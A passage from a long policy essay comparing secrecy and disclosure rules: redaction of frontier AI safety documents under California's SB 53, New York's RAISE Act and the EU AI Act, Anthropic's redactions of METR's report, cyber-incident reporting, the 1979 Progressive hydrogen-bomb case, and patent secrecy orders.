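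Nobody reviews the redactions in advance. If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty. An unnecessary redaction presumably makes a document non-compliant. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not have to send it to anyone, so the Attorney General would need some other reason to suspect a problem. A judge in a FOIA case, by contrast, can read the withheld record in private.

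Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must send the office a confidential report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours.

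The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that discovers a theft may therefore have no duty to report it under this clause until someone is injured or killed, when it is too late to get the weights back.

Both kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act, whatever they contain. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on public access, so they included a finding that publishing the reports could put people in danger or "compromise the response to an incident". The office may share incident reports with the governor, legislators, state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks. From 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Few companies are large enough to train these models, so the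 office may have to keep the annual report vague to stop readers from guessing which company it describes.

Employees provide another check, because a developer may not prevent staff who handle the risk of such incidents from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the Act. These employees may be the only people outside management who know what a redaction hides. The clause does not protect disclosures to a newspaper, and the public records exemption also covers the employees' reports.

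An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, who could have compared the published documents with the originals. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and legislators left the audits out of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its redaction clause is almost identical to the one in California's SB 53 (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026). Unlike SB 53, it says the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail" (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

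A new office in New York State opened its registration portal for large AI developers on November 10, 2026 (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, even when the office passes them to another agency, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

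The office may also consider new reporting or publication rules, including one that makes developers send it their frameworks (Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). If that rule required unredacted copies, New York would avoid the main gap in California's system.

The European Union has largely closed that gap for companies that cooperate. Article 78 of its AI Act requires officials to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public or national security. Officials may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a safety report on each of their most capable models,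 redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Meta declined to sign the code, and companies that have not signed it must show compliance in some other way. The Commission can also demand information and, in some cases, inspect a model directly.

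| Question | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the public may not see? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| On what grounds? | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law | The same | Protecting safeguards or sensitive commercial information |
| Which official gets the full text? | None automatically | None automatically, unless the office makes a new rule | The AI Office, from companies that signed |
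| How soon must developers report incidents? | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is it in force? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

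### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share.

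METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. The public could see only part of the basis for these findings because, METR wrote, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

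The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This goes further than SB 53 requires, because someone outside the company read the full text and described the gaps. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most useful for such evidence, but readers can't see it to judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

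Anthropic's reason for withholding this evidence is partly commercial and partly about a possible hazard. Information that speeds up a rival reduces Anthropic's lead, and if rapid AI progress is dangerous, it may also endanger other people. Under SB 53, the company could probably rely on trade secrecy alone, without having to show that the hazard was real. No American statute clearly required it to publish the evidence anyway. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the recently enacted transparency laws do not focus on signs that AI is automating AI research.

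An earlier public disclosure by Anthropic was compatible with the company's private estimate but gave a more reassuring impression. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

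Redactions are not always so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had argued in September against relying on evaluators' private judgment. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is so immature that companies do not yet make standard claims an auditor could cleanly verify. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the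 full version.

A British parliamentary committee did ask for it, but Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same heading (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case against publication but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

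Byrne made the stronger argument. The danger of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish the material, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few legislators who have agreed to keep it secret. Anthropic might worry about leaks, though White did not mention them in the letter.

### Reporting software flaws that attackers are using

Reports about AI models may contain dangerous information. Reports of software flaws that attackers are already using nearly always do, because other attackers could use the same flaw until someone fixes it. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of most products that contain software to report such flaws.

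A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must add general information about the product, the flaw and any remedies within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards them without delay to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The fine for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

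A manufacturer can ask the national team to delay forwarding a report, for example because researchers and the company have agreed to keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. The team may delay only for cybersecurity reasons and only as long as strictly necessary. In particularly exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first. The manufacturer may ask for this if the attacks seem confined to one country, if sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or if spreading them would itself create an imminent high risk.

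These exceptions delay only the onward sharing of the report. The manufacturer must still report the flaw to its national team on time, however dangerous the flaw is. Unlike an AI developer in California, it cannot decide alone that the details are too sensitive to share with the authorities.

### Cyberattacks and investors

A rule that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires public companies to tell investors about major cyberattacks. A company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

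A company's notice to investors about a cyberattack describes the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effects. The company may leave out technical details of its systems and their weaknesses if disclosing them would hamper its response. Investors can usually judge the financial damage without these details, so this compromise works better than redacting a flood map or virology paper, whose readers may need the missing information.

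News of an attack can be dangerous because it might prompt other criminals to look for the same flaw or warn a spy that investigators are watching. The company can postpone the notice if the Attorney General finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the delay can last a further 60 days, but only for national security. After that, the company needs an exemption from the SEC.

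A company normally asks for a delay through the FBI. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, officials consider whether disclosing the attack would be dangerous, not whether the attack itself was. A company can't get a delay just because it fears for its share price. Even a fairly small attack may qualify if it used a flaw that nobody can yet fix, but if everybody already knows how to defend against an attack, it may not qualify, however devastating it was.

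AT&T made the first prominent use of the rule. In April 2024 it learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in disclosure in May and June, and AT&T announced the theft on July 12. The records did not include the content of calls or messages, but they could show who had been in contact with whom. For almost three months, customers with a reason to hide their contacts did not know to take precautions. The public could not challenge the delay because it did not know about it.

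Critics of the rule think it still forces disclosure too early. Banking trade groups asked the SEC to rescind it in May 2025, arguing partly that criminals use it to put pressure on their victims. A ransomware gang had already tried this in November 2023, before the four-day deadline was in force, when it complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, had not reported the attack.

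### Are the stores of reports themselves targets?

More than 50 cybersecurity experts objected to the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty in an open letter in October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the act. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a real-time list of unfixed flaws. Criminals or foreign spies might steal the list, and the agencies themselves might use it for surveillance. The experts wanted manufacturers to report flaws only after a fix was available, and a ban on using the reports for spying or attacks. Legislators kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but added grounds for delaying onward sharing of the reports.

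Attackers have targeted the sensitive information that government agencies collect. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took unpublished company results, which traders used to make about $4 million. In January 2024 someone broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The cybersecurity agency that ran it found no evidence that the intruder had taken the files, which were encrypted. Private evaluators face the same problem. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called the incident a near miss.

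The worry about governments is also realistic. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the authorities within two days, and Microsoft has suggested that state-backed hackers probably benefited from this rule.

Defenders of the reporting duty reply that it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. Waiting for a fix would keep other potential victims ignorant while the attacks continued. An early warning also need not contain a working method of attack, so a thief who read it would still have to develop one. These are good arguments when criminals are already using a flaw widely. They are weaker when one careful spy agency has used it against a few targets, since a leak could lead to much more widespread attacks.

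AI reports raise a slightly different problem, because they may describe dangers that nobody has exploited yet. SB 53 deals with this partly by having developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments instead of the full assessments, and by restricting access to staff who need to know. A thief would learn less from a summary, but so would the office, which may find it hard to judge whether the developer's reasoning is sound.

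Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York give other states access to these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Those states could learn of a dangerous incident without passing their own reporting laws, but the reports would be easier to steal because an attacker could use the stolen password of any official with access.

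## Nuclear secrecy and the hydrogen bomb article

AI developers in California and New York decide for themselves which parts of their safety documents are too dangerous to publish, but Congress does not allow that choice for information about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nearly everything about how to build a nuclear weapon is secret until officials release it, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

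### Secret from the start

The Act calls this information Restricted Data and defines it as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. It does not mention who produced the information or where they got it.

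Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the first draft of the law would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found that line hard to draw, and news of Soviet spying broke while they were still debating. The final version controlled almost everything. A new Act in 1954 barely changed the definition but made declassification easier. Officials can now release information if publication poses no "undue risk" to national security, whereas the earlier law required them to find that it would do no harm.

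Most other government secrets fall under a presidential order, which works differently.

| Question | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| How does information become secret? | By fitting the definition, from the moment someone produces it | An authorised official decides to classify it |
| Can it cover private work? | Yes | Only if the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government |
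| Does the secrecy expire? | Only when officials declassify the information | Often on a set date |

Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret". Congress wanted to prevent anyone from revealing a discovery before officials could assess it, according to a government brief quoted in Goodale's *'Born Classified'* (1979), a column by a lawyer and executive at *The New York Times*. That aim is reasonable, since secrecy is of little use after publication. But the rule means that people can break the law by sharing their own ideas. Quist notes that a person without a security clearance might not have the right to keep what they have written.

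The Energy Department, which now administers the system, has softened it somewhat. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department presumes that new information within the definition is secret until its classification director rules on it. The director must consider, among other things, whether the information is already so widely known that secrecy would damage the system's credibility, and whether publication would help public discussion. The director may not classify the information if there is significant doubt. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private work, and they must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly.

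The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. Quist doubts that this kind of discretion fits the Act, under which the information is already secret and officials can only decide whether to release it.

For decades, private citizens and companies mostly did what officials asked. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their own uranium enrichment research at the commission's request.

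Under the Atomic Energy Act as it stood in 1979, a person who disclosed Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could get up to ten years in prison. The government could also ask a judge to block a disclosure in advance.

### The article and the request to check it

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, for an article about government secrecy and nuclear weapons. Morland was a former air force officer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that he spent about six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. The book is not a neutral source, because the four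 Argonne National Laboratory physicists who wrote it had commented on a draft of the article and later filed affidavits (sworn written statements) against the government's position.

Another reader's copy of the draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he sent it to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor, Samuel Day, had the finished article delivered to the department with a letter asking officials to verify its technical accuracy.

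Officials could not have done this without telling the magazine which of Morland's guesses were right. Today's regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming even what is already in print, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. In early March, the department instead told the editors that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The editors decided to publish in full, and their lawyer told the department that they would do so unless it promptly got a court order. The government sued on March 8.

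### Judge Warren's decision

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day and held a fuller hearing on March 26. He relied on affidavits that his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), described as numerous and complex. The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. Bethe, whose own article the government had cut in 1950, now supported the government. He stated that Morland had described the essential design of such weapons and that the public literature did not reveal that design.

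Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, answered that the facts were already public and that citizens needed them to judge nuclear policy. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, listed published sources for some of the ideas. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory also supported the magazine. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that Warren appoint a panel of experts to advise him, but he thought this would only add more opinions.

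Warren accepted that some of the information was already scattered across public sources, but concluded that the article also contained concepts "vital to the operation" of the bomb that he could not find there. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He also held that the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covers printing it in a magazine.

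Goodale had argued a few days earlier that it did not. Congress had used "communicate" and "publish" as different words in the Espionage Act, and a judge in the Pentagon Papers case had relied on the distinction. In that case, in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren gave three reasons for treating *The Progressive* differently:

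- The Pentagon Papers described events that were at least three years old.
- The government had not given convincing reasons why they threatened national security, beyond possible embarrassment.
- No statute had specifically authorised an order against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did so for Restricted Data.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe press freedom, but the error could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He decided the case on this "disparity of risk".

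Warren was uneasy about issuing the injunction, and he first offered the two sides an alternative. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested that they settle privately. Warren proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a respected lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances, who would have ten days to negotiate over the disputed passages. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction, which covered only the technical portions of the article.

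### How the case fell apart

The magazine appealed, and the defendants asked the U.S. Supreme Court to order the appeals court to move faster. In *Morland v. Sprecher*, decided in July 1979, the Court denied the request because the defendants had effectively given up any right to a quick hearing. Warren had meanwhile declined to lift the injunction, in an opinion that the government classified. The defendants could not read it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

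The Argonne physicists complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that officials' public affidavits had confirmed that Morland's description was essentially correct, which nobody could have deduced from public sources. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it anyway. The defence also relied on a weapons laboratory's 1956 progress report, which the government had declassified by mistake.

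Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information, planning to give the prize to the first entry that the department classified. Without having seen Morland's article, he wrote his own description of the bomb in a letter to another senator. The department classified that letter too and got a court order barring the *Daily Californian* from publishing it, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on September 16. This led the government to drop its case against *The Progressive*. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article came out in the November issue. The following year the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

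### Was Warren right?

Warren's decision depended on his beliefs that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, that the key material was not already public, and that the public could debate nuclear policy just as well without it.

Justice Potter Stewart had written in the Pentagon Papers case that a prior restraint required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren thought the government had met this test, but his own findings were more tentative. He found that the article "could" speed up another country's programme, which would still need years of work and a great deal of money. That is hard to reconcile with "immediate" damage. "Irreparable" is the easiest of the three words to defend, because nobody can recall a printed magazine.

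His comparison of the two possible mistakes is more persuasive than his use of Stewart's test. A smaller probability of harm can reasonably justify restraint when the harm is nuclear war. But by the same reasoning, a large enough feared harm would justify almost any restraint, however unlikely the harm was, and officials are the ones who describe the harm.

Some history supports Warren's view that small hints can matter. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, physicists there voluntarily withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that their programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result. Morland's article had no obvious effect of this kind. India said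 it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea said it tested one in 2017. There is no public evidence that either used the article, though such evidence would be hard to find even if they had.

Later evidence undermined the second belief. Warren had found no correct public description of the American design, but the government had released one of its own weapons reports. Hansen's letter showed that another amateur could piece together similar ideas. To illustrate how a skilled person can extract more from public sources than others notice, Warren had mentioned a British physicist who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. The example also weakens his conclusion, since a foreign weapons programme would employ people at least as skilled as Morland.

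An unconfirmed guess is still less useful than a confirmed one. The draft contained serious technical errors and no measurements, and DeVolpi and colleagues thought it had almost no value to another country without official verification. The lawsuit provided some of that verification, because a government that sues over a manuscript more or less has to publicly confirm that it is accurate. A government that responds in detail to a nuclear hobbyist risks confirming his work in the same way.

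Warren's third belief was better supported. Even the Argonne physicists thought, when they first read the draft, that Morland could have criticised government secrecy with far less detail about the bomb. They also argued that the public should have been able to debate in 1949 whether to build the hydrogen bomb, as government scientists did in secret. But for that debate, voters would have needed to know that the weapon was possible and how destructive it might be, not how to make one.

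The editors' best answer was that their article was about secrecy itself. They claimed that the government was guarding something an outsider could find out, and the details were their proof. Warren did not fully address this argument. The physicists' letter to Glenn raised a similar problem, because the department had classified a complaint about its own security. In both cases, a cleared and independent reader could have checked the claim without publishing the details. Warren's proposed panel might have done some of this, although he intended it to negotiate deletions, not to judge whether the secrecy was justified.

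### What the case left behind

No appeal court ruled on the injunction, so nobody knows whether it would have survived an appeal. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and this judge decided only whether to stop publication until a full trial, which never took place. A government lawyer could still cite the opinion as an example of a judge finding a prior restraint justified, and MTSU describes it as a continuing precedent. A defence lawyer would reply that the injunction kept an article out of print for over six months and then failed.

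The Act remains intact. By dropping the case, the government avoided a ruling on whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived, so that question remains open. The uncertainty may deter writers who cannot afford to fight the next test case. Officials also have reason to be cautious, because another lawsuit could confirm that a published secret is genuine, encourage imitators and lead a court to strike down part of the Act.

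### A secret assessment and a public archive

In two later disputes, people wanted the government to release nuclear information it held. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a peace group wanted the Navy to publish an environmental impact statement for new weapons bunkers at West Loch, near Pearl Harbor. The Navy admitted that the bunkers could hold nuclear weapons but would not say whether they did. The group feared an accident, partly because there were airfields nearby.

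The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major projects and to inform the public, but the duty to inform the public is subject to FOIA. An appeals court had tried to satisfy both sides by ordering a hypothetical statement, which would assess the storage of nuclear weapons at West Loch without revealing whether any were there. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that if the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to study the effects for its own use, but it could keep the study secret under Exemption 1, which covers classified records. Because the Navy could not disclose its plans, no court could check whether it had done the study.

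The ruling preserved part of the law's purpose, since a Navy that complied would still learn about the risks before it built anything, but nobody outside would know if it skipped the study. The justices might have reduced this problem by having a judge confirm in private that the study existed, though this could have revealed something about the weapons if the answer became public.

In 2006, Republicans in Congress, led by Representative Peter Hoekstra and Senator Pat Roberts, pressed for the online release of a huge collection of documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. They hoped that volunteers who read Arabic would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes that overworked government translators had missed. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, was reluctant, but his office opened a public website for the documents that March.

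That autumn the site posted accounts of Iraq's nuclear research from before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts told *The New York Times* that the accounts went beyond what was publicly available about building a bomb. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency were also alarmed. The government shut the site down on November 2, after the newspaper asked about the complaints. Earlier that year, the government had removed a document about nerve agents from the site, so it had some warning that the collection was hazardous.

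The papers' Iraqi origin did not exempt them from American nuclear secrecy law. Quist reads the Atomic Energy Act as covering information about other countries' programmes too. The government had therefore published the kind of material that it might have sued a magazine for printing. The failure was mostly one of review, since the archive was too large for nuclear experts to read before it went online and the legislators wanted it released quickly. UN officials had been more careful in 2002, when they removed sensitive passages from Iraq's weapons declaration before giving it to most members of the Security Council.

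### Can an AI model produce Restricted Data?

The words "all data concerning" do not require a human author, so a chatbot's description of a weapon design would probably be Restricted Data as soon as the chatbot produced it. The Energy Department's rules for private work are slightly less clear, because they cover information "privately generated by persons in the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations defines a person as an individual, a company or another entity, and does not mention software. A judge would probably still apply the rules by treating the developer or the user as the person who generated the text.

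Producing Restricted Data is not a crime, but communicating it to an unauthorised person can be. A developer whose chatbot sends a weapon design to a customer has arguably communicated it. The government would also have to show that the company had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help another country. That would be difficult if the company had not expected the chatbot's answer, but might be easier if its own tests had predicted it.

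Those tests are awkward to run, however, because AI models make mistakes and most employees of an AI company cannot tell a working weapon design from a plausible wrong one. The government scientists who can tell are not allowed to confirm the answer to people without clearances. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, found a partial solution. The agency gave the company a shareable list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for dangerous conversations.

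The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have the Energy Department's national laboratories routinely test the most advanced AI models for nuclear risks over seven years and report to Congress annually. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill in July. It covers developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect the developers' trade secrets.

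This is a sensible way to handle the secrecy problem, because developers give the model to people with clearances, who don't have to share the secrets. It would miss dangerous models from smaller developers, and the government might not be able to tell a developer everything it learned about the developer's model.

KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill lists the "generation of restricted data" as one of several kinds of "AI nuclear incident". The bill's sponsors evidently think a model can produce such data. But the bill is mainly about research, and listing this as an incident would not settle who is legally responsible for the output. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the reporter that the testing was "not putting guardrails on it" and that legislators would discuss guardrails later.

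### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people want to go further and make dangerous AI research secret, as Congress did with nuclear science. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this might work in American law. It does not argue that such secrecy should be a priority, but it treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent. An agency could classify certain research methods, even those discovered by a private company or university, so that hostile governments and criminals could not simply read about them.

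No agency has this power now, because ordinary classification does not reach purely private research and the Atomic Energy Act covers AI research only where it concerns nuclear weapons or materials. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. They expect judges to treat an order against publishing a paper as a prior restraint and to apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. A government that wanted to suppress a paper on training AI would have to prove that this paper would lead to a disaster, and Mark and Scher doubt that predictions alone would be enough. (Courts have treated computer code somewhat differently from research papers, which might make a restriction on software easier to defend.)

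Controlling AI would also depend more on secrecy than controlling nuclear weapons does. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to look for. AI developers need a lot of computing power, but Mark and Scher expect the physical barriers to be much lower. If so, a leaked method would be more useful to whoever got it, and officials would have fewer other ways to stop them.

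Legislators would also have to define what information to restrict. That problem defeated the first draft of the 1946 law, and it would probably be worse for AI. A better training method may improve a model's translations, medical advice and ability to help with weapons all at once. A definition as broad as "all data concerning" advanced AI would cover much of computer science, while a narrow one might miss the discovery that mattered. The physicists who held back their papers in 1940 did not need a definition, because they knew one another, agreed about the danger and could decide case by case. AI companies can withhold research in the same way, and often do, but they compete with one another and also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

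## Patent secrecy orders and restraint in cryptography

Outside the nuclear field, the closest American equivalent to Restricted Data covers only people who apply for a patent. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. In return, the inventor must describe it well enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it, and the Patent Office publishes the description. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can withhold the patent after receiving the description and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention.

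Congress first authorised patent secrecy orders in World War I and revived them in World War II. In *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, Nestor (2026) explains that the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended them into peacetime shortly before a treaty with Japan would have ended the orders then in force.

### How a secrecy order works

Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The government keeps the current list secret, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) obtained the 1971 version through FOIA. It included chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. If an application matches the list, the office sends it to an agency that might want it kept secret. If the agency's head decides that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the office "must issue a secrecy order", according to a Federal Register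 notice (2025).

A defence agency that wants a secrecy order doesn't have to convince anyone else. The House Committee on Government Operations complained in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the "Patent and Trademark Office waits table for invention secrecy." The office could do little more than point out that an invention was already in print. The committee also found that defence agencies had delegated the decision on secrecy well down the ranks.

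The mildest secrecy orders only restrict exports, while the strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and any right to compensation, and can go to prison for up to two years.

In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. For decades agencies did not have to renew orders, because President Truman's declaration of emergency in December 1950 kept them in force until March 1979. An inventor can ask for an order to be lifted and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing what the agency objected to.

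The inventor can claim compensation from the agency once the Patent Office finds that the invention qualifies for a patent, and can sue if the agency refuses. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". It heard that inventors had filed 29 claims against the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten and settled eight. Defence agencies argued that an order cost the inventor nothing if the government was the only potential buyer and did not use the invention.

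When the committee reported in 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified, and it is still very hard to get one to do so. In *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles argued that an order had violated the First Amendment. The judge would not hear that claim because the government had already lifted the order, so the injury was in the past. But an inventor who sues while an order is in force can't discuss the invention openly, and the government may invoke the state secrets privilege. Nestor proposes letting inventors bring the claim after the order ends.

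Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The table gives the Patent Office's figures, from Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
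| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The total number of secrecy orders reached 6,543 in fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked for only two of the 356 new orders in 2024 and none in the four years before, so any influence it has over civilian cryptography seldom comes through the Invention Secrecy Act.

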